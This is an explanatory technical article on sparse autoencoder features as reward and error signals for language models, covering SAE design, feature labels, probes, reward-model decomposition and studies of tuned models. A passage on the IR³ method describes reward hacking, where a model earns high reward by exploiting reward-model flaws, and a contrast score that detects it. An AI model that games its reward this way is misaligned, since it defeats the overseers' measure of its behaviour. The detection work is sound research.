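# Sparse autoencoder features as reward and error signals for language models

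## The basics of sparse autoencoders and reward signals

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents a language model's internal numbers as a short list of active features. Researchers can describe many of these features in plain words. For example, one feature responds to legal terms and another to apostrophes. SAEs were first used in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. More recently, several groups have used the same features to evaluate what a model writes, whether by scoring whole responses, spotting mistakes, or working out which words in a long answer helped make it correct.

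A reward signal is any number used in training to rate how good a model's output or token was. An error signal is a number meant to show that an output, a step of reasoning or a judgement is wrong.

### Hidden states, and why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers in every hidden state. Most SAE work uses the residual stream, a running total kept for each token. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, a part called the MLP transforms each token's numbers separately, and both add their output to the total. The hidden state after layer 20 is therefore the token's starting numbers plus everything the first 20 layers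 added to them.

Some neurons (single units of the network) can be understood by reading such a list one position at a time, finding out what makes number 17 go up, then number 18, and so on. For many neurons, this fails badly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and knowing that it is active tells a reader very little.

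The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If each concept gets its own direction, and only a few concepts are present at any one token, the overlap between directions causes little interference. The drawback is that each coordinate helps represent many concepts.

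Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Neurons can also have several meanings for other reasons. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common inputs, A to D, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron comes on only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it comes on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings, even though nothing here is in superposition. For practical purposes, directions in activation space are a better unit to look for than single neurons in either case.

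### From hidden state to sparse code

An SAE looks for those directions by writing a signal as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Neuroscientists applied this idea to natural images in the 1990s and compared the results with cells in the visual cortex. In autumn 2023 two groups showed that it works on language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied it mainly to the residual streams of two small models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer model.

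Call the hidden state x, a vector of d numbers. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes

z = activation(W_enc(x − b))

Here b is a learned vector that the encoder subtracts from x to centre the data. The matrix W_enc has one row for each feature, and multiplying a row with x − b measures how far the hidden state points in that row's direction. The activation function then sets nearly all of the results to zero, which gives the sparse code z, with one entry for each feature. When an entry is non-zero, the feature "fires" on that token, and the entry's value is the feature's activation strength.

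The second half, the decoder, tries to get the hidden state back:

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in hidden-state space. The decoder takes the directions of the active features, multiplies each by its activation strength, and adds them up. So a feature has both a strength, which changes from token to token, and a direction, which stays fixed once training ends. (Many papers write "latent" for what is here a feature, to keep the learned unit apart from the concept it may or may not stand for.)

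In the standard early form, training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The SAE's training loss has two terms. The first is the squared distance between the hidden state and the SAE's reconstruction of it. The second is the sum of the feature activations, multiplied by a constant λ that the experimenter chooses. The language model stays frozen, and the SAE is trained only on its hidden states (8 billion samples of MLP activity in Bricken and colleagues' work), without labels for which concepts to find.

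An SAE has more features than the hidden state has numbers, so without the second term, which encourages sparsity, it could rebuild x perfectly by copying it, and the features would mean nothing. Sparsity also makes the problem solvable, because thousands of feature activations can't be recovered from a few hundred numbers unless nearly all of the activations are zero.

### Four sparsity rules

Experimenters want to limit the number of active features, which papers write as L0, but this count gives no useful gradient because a slight change to an activation leaves it the same. The L1 penalty in the formula above is the early workaround. It penalises the total size of the activations and keeps the activation function as a plain ReLU, which turns negative values into zeros. However, it also causes shrinkage, where the SAE reports every strength as a little too low. For a single active feature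 whose direction has length one and whose true strength is a, minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2. The SAE could also reduce the penalty by making all activations tiny and all decoder columns long, which keeps the reconstruction the same, so experimenters fix the columns at unit length.

TopK SAEs replace the L1 penalty with a fixed limit on active features. The encoder keeps the k largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the experimenter chooses the sparsity directly. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) introduced this rule to language-model SAEs. They found that it reconstructed hidden states better than ReLU with L1 at the same sparsity, and that the gap widened as the SAEs grew.

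BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens instead of exactly k for each token, so a complicated token can use more features than a simple one while the average stays at k. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which introduced the method, reports better reconstruction at the same average sparsity but does not directly test whether people find the features equally readable.

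JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold. Activations above the threshold pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. Training directly penalises the number of active features, using an approximate gradient because the count has no useful one.

The choice between TopK and JumpReLU matters when activations are used as scores. Under TopK, a feature can have the same pre-activation on two tokens but be zeroed on one of them because other features were stronger there. Under JumpReLU, a feature's value depends only on its own pre-activation and threshold.

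### Width, dead features and public suites

The width of an SAE is its number of features. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on the activations of 512 neurons, and mostly analyzed one with 4,096 features. Within a year, Gao and colleagues had trained an SAE with 16 million features on hidden states from GPT-4. Wider SAEs can represent more specific concepts, and larger language models need wider SAEs to reach the same reconstruction quality.

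An SAE's width can overstate how many features it uses, because some stop firing early in training and never fire again. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their features died, and they cite an earlier Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive. Bricken and colleagues had periodically reset dead features to match data the SAE was reconstructing poorly. Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a small extra loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. This reduced the share of dead features to 7% in their largest SAE.

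An SAE can reconstruct hidden states well without being informative. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving every possible hidden state its own feature, but we would learn nothing from it. Reconstruction scores also depend heavily on the measure. When they replaced the real hidden state inside GPT-4 with the output of their 16-million-feature SAE, the model kept 98.2% of its performance on one common measure, which compares the drop in performance with the drop from wiping out the hidden state. On a stricter measure, the modified model predicted text only as well as one trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

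Few groups now need to train their own SAE. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides public SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. They use TopK with k at 50 or 100 and widths from 32K to 128K, and almost none of their features are dead. The SAEs for Qwen3-8B each have about 65,000 features, of which at most 100 are active on a given token. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) is a similar suite from Google DeepMind for its Gemma 3 models. It mainly uses JumpReLU, with widths from 16K to about a million.

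### How a feature gets its label

Training a sparse autoencoder produces thousands of numbered features without names. The standard way to name them is to run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages on which each feature fires most strongly. A capable language model then writes a short description of what each feature's passages share, and this description becomes the feature's label.

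In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to interpret features. One feature fired on a chemistry calculation ending in a boxed answer, a remark that some approach makes code reusable, and an argument about a function growing without bound. GPT-4o described the common thread as technical or analytical contexts, and the paper lists the feature as "Calculations and programming".

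Cunningham and colleagues added a check, following an earlier method from OpenAI. They gave a language model only the label, asked it to predict how strongly the feature would fire on other passages, and took the correlation between prediction and truth as the label's score. They printed the results for the first five features in their dictionary, an arbitrary choice and so a fair sample of what came out:

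| Label written by GPT-4 | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of individual names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
| The number "5", with weaker activity on personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

A perfect label would score 1, and a label with no predictive value would score about 0. On average, sparse autoencoder features scored better than single neurons or other ways of splitting up the activation space, most clearly in the early layers. The advantage had nearly vanished by the last layer.

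The labelling model is mostly shown text where a feature fires most strongly, so its labels can be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores highly for this unit but is far too broad. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that fires on apostrophes. When they removed it from the hidden state, the model gave a lower probability to a following "s", which is good evidence that the feature does what its label claims. But different features fire on the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't", so the label "apostrophes" is also too broad. Labels are therefore hypotheses, and how well they hold up is a separate research question.

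An experimenter can also start from the property. They collect texts with and without it, average each feature's activation over each group, and pick the features with the largest difference. This finds features associated with, say, French text or toxic language, whether or not anyone has labelled them.

### Probes

There is a much simpler way to read a property from a hidden state, and it is the natural rival to everything an SAE does in this area. A probe is a small classifier, usually a logistic regression:

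p = sigmoid(w · x + c)

The experimenter collects hidden states, labels each one by whether it has the property (for example, the sentence is in French or the answer is correct), and fits the weights w and the constant c to those labels. This gives a single direction for detecting that one property.

The main difference between a probe and an SAE is that only the probe needs labels for training. The probe learns only what those labels pick out. An SAE finds thousands of directions at once, which are named afterwards. A probe on Qwen3-8B has 4,097 parameters, while an SAE of *Qwen-Scope*'s width on the same hidden state has over half a billion. Someone who already knows what to look for and has examples has little obvious reason to use an SAE. The case for the SAE is strongest when nobody has thought of the property yet, when labels are scarce, or when a person needs to see what a score is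 based on.

Probes can also be trained on SAE features. Gao and colleagues took 61 yes-or-no tasks, fitted a small probe to each single feature, and kept the best feature for each task. The scores improved over the course of SAE training, although the SAE was trained without task labels, and they beat the scores from single positions of the raw hidden state. A probe on the whole hidden state is a stronger baseline, however, and Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, notes that recent comparisons with methods trained on labels have put the quality of SAEs in doubt.

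### Reward models

A reward model gives a response a score meant to predict human preference. Engineers normally make one from a language model by replacing the part that predicts the next token with a layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y.

People find it hard to say that an answer deserves 7.3, but they can say which of two answers they prefer. So the training data consist of pairs, a chosen response y_c and a rejected one y_r to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into a probability that the first response wins:

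P(y_c beats y_r) = sigmoid(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the pairs. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. A reward of 3 therefore means little unless we know the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

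The loss also does not depend on why people preferred a response. If people happened to prefer the longer response in most pairs, a model that rewarded length would achieve a low loss. Zhang and colleagues say this opacity motivated their work, because a score alone does not show whether the model has learned human values or an accidental pattern in the data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the score as its reward signal, so it trains the language model towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

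### One reward for every token

Some tasks do not need a reward model. A program can check the final answer to a maths problem or run model-written code against tests. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and one widely used algorithm for it is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), from 2024.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEPO*, set out how it assigns credit. The model writes a group of responses to the same question, and the checker gives each a reward, for instance 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then computes each response's advantage, which is how much better it did than its group:

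A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose right responses get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, and two responses out of eight are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

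Every token in a response then receives that response's advantage. The update raises the probability of all tokens in a right answer and lowers the probability of all tokens in a wrong one, with limits that keep each update small. If a response makes an error in its third line, corrects it in its tenth and ends with the right number, the tokens containing the error also receive +1.73. A wrong response with nine sound steps and one bad one receives −0.58 on the tokens in all ten steps.

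Some of this averages out over many thousands of questions, since sound steps appear more often in right answers. But learning this way is slow, and Zhao and colleagues cite three earlier papers on the same problem. Determining which tokens contributed to the final reward, or to its loss, is called credit assignment. One existing remedy is to train a second model to score each step, but this requires labeled steps or a compute-intensive search to produce them. SAE features are attractive here because an SAE already produces a new set of feature activations at every token, without any labels.

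### Error signals and reconstruction error

An error signal can be, for example, the output of a probe trained on right and wrong answers, the activation of a feature that fires on faulty code, or a reward model's score when it falls below some level. A training procedure can turn an error signal into a reward signal by subtracting it from the reward.

The SAE's reconstruction error, x − x̂, is the part of the hidden state that the SAE fails to rebuild. A large reconstruction error does not mean that the text is wrong. An SAE may rebuild the hidden states of the false sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" almost perfectly, since the words are common and the sentence is ordinary, and do badly on a correct proof in unusual notation. The error still matters for any signal made from features, because it may contain information that the features lack and that a probe on the full hidden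 state can use.

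## The arithmetic of scoring with features

Most reward models compute a hidden state x at the last token of the prompt and response, then take its dot product with a learned weight vector u to get the reward, u · x. Many also add a constant, which cancels when we compare two responses. An SAE expresses x as a sum of feature directions, so it also splits the reward into a sum, with one term for each active feature.

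### Splitting a reward by feature

A hidden state equals the SAE's reconstruction plus whatever the reconstruction missed:

x = x̂ + (x − x̂)

The reconstruction x̂ is the learned vector b plus each feature's activation z_i times its decoder direction d_i. Multiplying everything by u gives

u · x = Σ z_i (u · d_i) + u · b + u · (x − x̂)

This equation holds exactly for any SAE, good or bad, because it only rearranges terms.

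The number u · d_i is the feature's reward weight. If it is 0.5, each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the reward. The weight depends only on the reward head and the decoder, so a researcher can compute it for every feature without running the model on any text. With an SAE like those in *Qwen-Scope*, each response has at most 100 feature terms to inspect. The term u · b is the same for every response. The last term, u · (x − x̂), is the part of the reward that the features don't account for.

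*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), an open-source library for analysing reward models, gives u · d_i as a closed-form measure of how much each feature matters to the reward. The library's formula is approximate because it leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error. Nadaf had not yet applied the formula to a trained SAE, and lists as a next experiment testing whether a few features account for most of the reward.

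*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same split and calls it a reward scorecard. The method starts with a model trained on human feedback, without access to the reward model used in that training. The researchers train a new reward network to pick out the trained model's responses from those of the model before training, then train an SAE on the hidden state just before the network's reward head.

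### A worked example

Suppose a hidden state has only three numbers, x = (3, 1, 0.2), and the reward head is u = (0.5, −0.8, 2). The SAE has six features, one pointing up and one pointing down each of the three axes, A, B and C. b is zero, and a TopK rule keeps the two strongest features.

| Feature | Direction | Before TopK | Activation | Reward weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
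| A− | (−1, 0, 0) | −3 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| B+ | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| B− | (0, −1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C+ | (0, 0, 1) | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C− | (0, 0, −1) | −0.2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Feature A+ activates at 3 and B+ at 1, so the reconstructed state is (3, 1, 0), with a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04. The full reward is 1.5 − 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.1. The features account for 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7 of it, and the part missing from the reconstruction accounts for the other 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

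This SAE loses only 0.4% of the squared length of x, which is excellent by the usual measure, but it loses 36% of the reward. SAE training weights errors in all directions equally, while the reward head puts its largest weight on the axis where this hidden state has its smallest value.

The missing part can also change a comparison. Suppose a second response has the hidden state (3, 1, −0.2). It has the same code as the first response, so its feature score is also 0.7, but its full reward is 0.3. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 0.8 gap in full reward gives the first response a 69% chance of winning, while the feature scores alone give it 50%.

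Beigi and colleagues reduce this loss by adding a term to the SAE's training objective:

λ (u · x − u · x̂)²

In the example this term equals 0.16λ, because the missing reward is 0.4. The term pushes the SAE to use its features on directions that affect the reward. But the SAE is then fitted to one reward head, and its features may describe the hidden state less well in general.

Another option is to check, before using an SAE, how much its reconstruction damages the model's behaviour. *SteerRM* (2026) applies public SAEs trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to a different model, the reward model under study. It therefore compares SAEs from two places in the network by how well their reconstructions preserve the reward model's behaviour.

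Training another SAE on the reconstruction error only partly helps. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) separates this error into a part that a linear function of x can predict and a part that it can't. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it less well and had less interpretable features. A probe on the full hidden state can easily recover the linear part.

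### Changing what a feature is worth

Suppose someone wants the model to penalize whatever B+ represents more heavily and doubles its weight from −0.8 to −1.6. The feature score of the original response falls from 0.7 to 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1. A response with the hidden state (3, −1, 0.2) activates B− instead, and its feature score stays at 2.3 because B+ is inactive.

Doubling the second number in u instead would be a much blunter change. The full reward of the first response would fall from 1.1 to 0.3, that of the other would rise from 2.7 to 3.5, and the reward of any other response with a non-zero second coordinate would also change. Zhang and colleagues apply a learned linear head to the code in their reward model, and rely on this property of features to adjust preferences after training.

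The edit affects every response in which the feature fires, regardless of the feature's label. If B+ is labeled "rude language" but also fires on quoted dialogue, the edit penalizes quoted dialogue too.

### Conditions for the split

The split needs a single linear head. ArmoRM, one of the two reward models that Nadaf analyzes, scores 19 separate objectives and mixes the scores in proportions that depend on the prompt, so no single direction u describes it. *reward-lens* approximates u with the average of the 19 directions. The method does not apply to a head that is truly nonlinear.

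The SAE also has to come immediately before the head. If it is placed at a middle layer, the remaining layers apply further nonlinear transformations, so u · d_i no longer gives the feature's effect on the final score. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by discarding the layers above their SAE and training a new head.

Even at the last layer, the arithmetic is complicated by the fact that many models rescale the hidden state to a standard size just before the head. Nadaf treats the rescaling as part of u to keep the analysis linear. But suppose the model divides each hidden state by its root-mean-square value. In the example that value is about 1.83, so one unit of B+ contributes −0.8 / 1.83, or about −0.44. If the first number in x were 6 instead of 3, the divisor would be about 3.51 and the same unit would contribute −0.23. The contributions still add up within each response, but a feature's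 reward weight varies from one response to another.

These contributions also don't necessarily measure causal effects. Nadaf tested this on attention and MLP parts instead of SAE features. The residual stream is a running total, so the same arithmetic gives each part's contribution to the reward. Nadaf compared these contributions with patching, which means copying a part's output from the run on the rejected response into the run on the preferred one and measuring how much the reward changes. Across the 64 parts of each model, the rank correlation averaged −0.26 for the Skywork reward model and −0.03 for ArmoRM. For Skywork on a helpfulness question, the last MLP contributed the most, 5.60 reward units, but patching it had almost no effect, while patching the first MLP changed the reward by 30.31 units.

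This test used only one pair of responses for each of three qualities in each model, so the exact correlations mean little. But the gap has a general cause, since early layers feed into every layer after them and later layers can substitute for one another.

An SAE directly before the head mostly avoids this problem, because only the rescaling and the head come after it. Removing a feature there lowers the reward by that feature's contribution, apart from the effect of the rescaling. But the contribution doesn't explain why the feature fired, which depends on the layers below.

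### Five ways to turn a code into a signal

The reward split needs an existing reward head. Researchers also build signals from the code without one.

The simplest signal is a single feature's activation, or whether that activation exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, B+ flags the hidden state (3, 1, 0.2) but not (3, −1, 0.2). Someone has to choose the feature, by its label or by its behaviour on examples.

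Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank features by their labels. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room", o1 ranked a feature labelled as mentions of living rooms first and one about scientific equipment last. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) instead uses each feature's raw activation as a score and keeps the feature that best separates positive from negative examples. This test is demanding because a single feature has to capture the property.

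A **learned linear head** computes the score as Σ w_i z_i, with weights w_i trained on labelled examples or preference pairs instead of set to u · d_i. A linear head on x must give B+ and B− opposite weights (−0.8 and 0.8 in the table), but a learned head on the code can penalise both. The learned head also has many more weights to fit, so Kantamneni and colleagues first kept only the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differs most between the two classes.

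*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the SAE only to choose directions. It selects the 128 features whose firing rate on good responses most exceeds their rate on bad ones, and the 128 with the largest gap the other way. It then takes the dot product of the raw hidden state with each of these 256 decoder directions and trains a small network on the results. In the worked example, the dot product of x with the C+ direction is 0.2, although C+ has an activation of zero. This variant can therefore recover some of what the code loses, if the selection includes the right directions.

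**A contrast between good and bad examples.** The selection steps above are already contrasts of a kind. Beigi and colleagues turn one into a signal for reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward by exploiting flaws in the reward model. They need a small set of responses known to be hacked. For each feature they compute

H_i = (mean contribution on hacked responses − usual mean contribution) / usual standard deviation

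The method flags a feature if H_i is above 2 and its mean contribution on the hacked responses is positive. Subtracting the usual mean avoids flagging features just because they always contribute a lot. Suppose a feature for padding contributes 0.9 on average on hacked responses, against a usual mean of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its H is (0.9 − 0.3)/0.2 = 3, so the method flags it. A feature for useful detail contributes 2.0 on hacked responses, against a usual 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. It adds more reward than the padding feature, but its H is only (2.0 − 1.8)/0.5 = 0.4, so the method doesn't flag it. The flagged features' contributions to a new response add up to an error signal, and the other features make up a cleaned reward.

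**Similarity between codes.** Two tokens have similar codes if the same features fire in similar proportions. The usual measure is the cosine, which for codes is 1 when the proportions match and 0 when no feature fires in both. The codes of (3, 1, 0.2) and (3, −1, 0.2) share A+ but not the B features, and their cosine is 0.9. Zhao and colleagues give credit to a token if its code is more similar to codes from correct answers than to codes from incorrect ones. An obvious baseline is the same calculation on raw hidden states, which have a cosine of 0.80 for this pair.

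*Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2024) penalizes changes in feature activations to stop a model from drifting too far from a reference model while it trains on human preferences. A common method compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token at every position. With the vocabulary of Google's Gemma models and a text of 1,024 tokens, that requires more than 260 million numbers for each model. The paper's method instead pools each feature's activation over the tokens and takes the k strongest features in each model. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the two models' pooled activations, divided by k. If the reference model has A+ at 3 and B+ at 1, the trained model has A+ at 3 and B+ at 2, and k is 2, the penalty is (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5.

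These signals depend on feature labels to very different degrees. (The labelled examples that some of these methods need are a separate matter.)

| Signal | What people supply | If a feature label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, chosen by its label | Trust in the label | The signal measures the wrong thing |
| One feature, chosen on examples | Examples with and without the property | The signal stays the same |
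| Learned linear head | Labelled examples or preference pairs | Scores stay the same, but explanations and manual edits go wrong |
| Contrast | Good and bad examples | Flags stay the same, but people may misread them |
| Similarity | Correct and incorrect answers | The signal stays the same |
| Penalty on changes | A reference model | The penalty stays the same |

A method can move into the first row if it adds a step that reads labels. *SAFER* (2025) compares activations on chosen and rejected responses, which needs no feature labels, but then asks GPT-4o which of the selected features are relevant to safety. If GPT-4o misclassifies a feature, the method wrongly keeps or drops it.

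Methods that ignore feature labels and contrast two groups of examples will pick up any difference between the groups. If the bad responses are longer, these methods will select features that track length, and reading the labels is one of the few ways a person would notice.

### What features can add to the hidden state

The SAE computes the code z only from the hidden state x. Any classifier on z is therefore also a classifier on x, with the encoder as its first step, so the best possible classifier on x must do at least as well as the best possible classifier on z. This is the data processing inequality from information theory. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) describes an SAE as a message system in which a sender transmits only the code and a receiver uses the decoder to recover an approximation of x. In the worked example, the receiver gets "A+ 3, B+ 1" whether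 the third number was 0.2 or −0.2.

Features can still be useful for scoring, because the inequality applies to classifiers with no limit on their form, training data or computing power, and real classifiers have all of these limits. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. By the standard measure, the messages contain a lot of information about the enemy's plans, but nobody can use it until someone decrypts them. *Data Checklist* (2024) applies the same idea to features in general, which create no new information but can make existing information easier to use.

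A restricted classifier can benefit from using the code instead of x. Suppose a response is faulty whenever the second number in x is far from zero in either direction, so that 1 and −1 are both bad and 0 is good. A linear probe on x can't learn this rule, because its score for 0 is always halfway between its scores for 1 and −1. A linear head on the code can learn it by giving B+ and B− the same positive weight. A small neural network on x could learn the rule too, so the advantage disappears with a more flexible classifier.

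Features may also help when labels are scarce. Suppose that one of 65,536 features tracks the property perfectly, and that the experimenter has a few examples, half with the property and half without. A useless feature that fires at random on half of all texts matches n examples by luck with probability 1/2ⁿ. About 64 useless features would match 10 examples, but the expected number that match 20 is only 0.06, so 20 examples are probably enough to find the right feature. A probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers can fit 20 examples perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of which will be wrong on new text. But if the SAE has split the property across thirty features or missed it, there is no single right feature for the 20 examples to find.

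*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) makes a related case for simple classifiers. A large reward model can fit a limited set of preferences in many ways, some of which lead to reward hacking. A small classifier on the hidden states of a trained model has fewer ways to go wrong, and it needs fewer examples if the model already represents the property. The paper's classifiers are probes, and its "features" are concepts that the probes read from hidden states rather than SAE features. The argument therefore supports an ordinary probe as much as an SAE.

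The remaining case is a shift in the data. Suppose all the faulty code in the training examples comes from one website with unusual formatting. A probe may learn a mixture of the fault and the formatting, and fail on code from elsewhere. With SAE features, a person could see that one of the selected features tracks formatting and remove it. This works only if the SAE has separate features for the fault and the formatting, and the fault feature still fires on the new code.

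These reasons to expect features to help have not held up well in direct comparisons so far. Kantamneni and colleagues found that features had no consistent advantage over simpler classifiers when labels were few or wrong, classes were unbalanced, or the data had shifted. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

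## What features show when existing models are inspected

SAE features can reveal properties that nobody thought to look for, so several groups have used them to examine trained models, searching for traces of the reward a model was trained on, bad examples in preference data, and the cause of unexpected behaviour.

The value of these findings depends heavily on what the researchers compared them with. We learn little from finding a feature for film reviews in a model tuned on film reviews unless we know whether the model had that feature before tuning.

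### Traces of the training reward

In a 2023 forum post, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues studied what features show about the reward used to tune a model. They used small open models from the Pythia family and rewards simple enough to write down. One reward came from VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive). The reward for a text was the sum of its words' ratings, divided by 5 and limited to between −10 and +10.

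SAE features vary between training runs, so the researchers trained two SAEs of different widths on each layer and kept the features whose directions matched most closely. GPT-4 then labelled these features. In another experiment, the researchers used a sentiment classifier to reward Pythia-70m for continuing film reviews in a positive tone. They examined 50 features, ten from each of the five layers that tuning had changed most. In the tuned model, 21 of the 50 had labels about opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 in the untuned model.

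Marks and colleagues found the count of 13 suspicious, since a general language model is very unlikely to spend a quarter of its features on film opinions. GPT-4 was given only film reviews as examples of the features firing, so it could easily have described a feature for negative opinions in general as one for negative film reviews. Most of the 21 may therefore come from the choice of text, and the remaining gap of eight features in one small model is weak evidence.

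Marks, Abdullah and colleagues used a probe instead of a count of labels in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024). They tuned small models to produce positive words from the VADER list, helpful and harmless answers, or (deliberately) toxic answers. For each goal they wrote matched texts, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They passed the model's MLP activations on each text through SAEs and measured the distance between the "great" and "okay" versions. They treated this distance as implicit positive feedback, and the distance between "awful" and "okay", with a minus sign, as implicit negative feedback. They then trained a linear probe to predict these numbers from the SAE outputs and compared its predictions with the true reward.

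For the VADER goal, the measure was Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if both rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Model | Kendall's tau | p-value | Positive words given the right sign | Negative words given the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 | 82.4% | 90.6% |
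| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 | 76.4% | 84.2% |
| Untrained probe | −0.037 | 0.55 | | |

Only the Pythia-160m result is statistically significant, and it is small. A tau of 0.093 means the probe ordered about 55% of word pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The sign accuracies look much better, but they are hard to reconcile with the taus. A probe that usually gets the sign right should rank most positive words above most negative ones, which would normally give a far higher tau. Most of the test words may have had the same sign. Marks and colleagues mention that the probe's training data were highly imbalanced.

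For the other two goals, the probe only had to tell positive texts from negative ones, and it was right at least 99.8% of the time in all four models. But any competent language model probably represents toxic and polite text differently even before preference tuning. The accuracy figures cover only tuned models, so they don't show that the feedback caused the difference.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 which features were relevant to the VADER goal and removed those features. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 for Pythia-160m and from 2.07 to 1.96 for Pythia-70m, and stayed at 1.43 for GPT-Neo. Removing the same number of unrelated features would have shown how much of these drops to expect from removing any set of features that size.

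Marks and colleagues say that probes on the raw activations would support their main claims equally well, and that they used SAEs to make it easier to see which features a probe relies on. They also warn that an SAE may learn combinations of features, or features the model doesn't have.

### Reward errors inside a frozen model

A model can also represent rewards that are only described in its prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for such representations in Llama 3 70B. Without tuning the model, they gave it a record of earlier choices and rewards in a simple game and had it choose the next move.

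The quantity they looked for was the temporal-difference (TD) error, a standard learning signal in reinforcement learning. An agent keeps an estimate Q of the total future reward it expects from each action in each state. After an action, it compares that estimate with what happened:

TD error = reward + γ × (best Q in the next state) − (old Q)

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an agent expected 0.2 from going left, received nothing right away, and arrived in a state where its best action is worth 1. With γ = 0.9, the TD error is 0 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so going left was better than expected. With a learning rate of 0.5, the agent then moves its estimate halfway towards the new value of 0.9, from 0.2 to 0.55. This procedure is called Q-learning.

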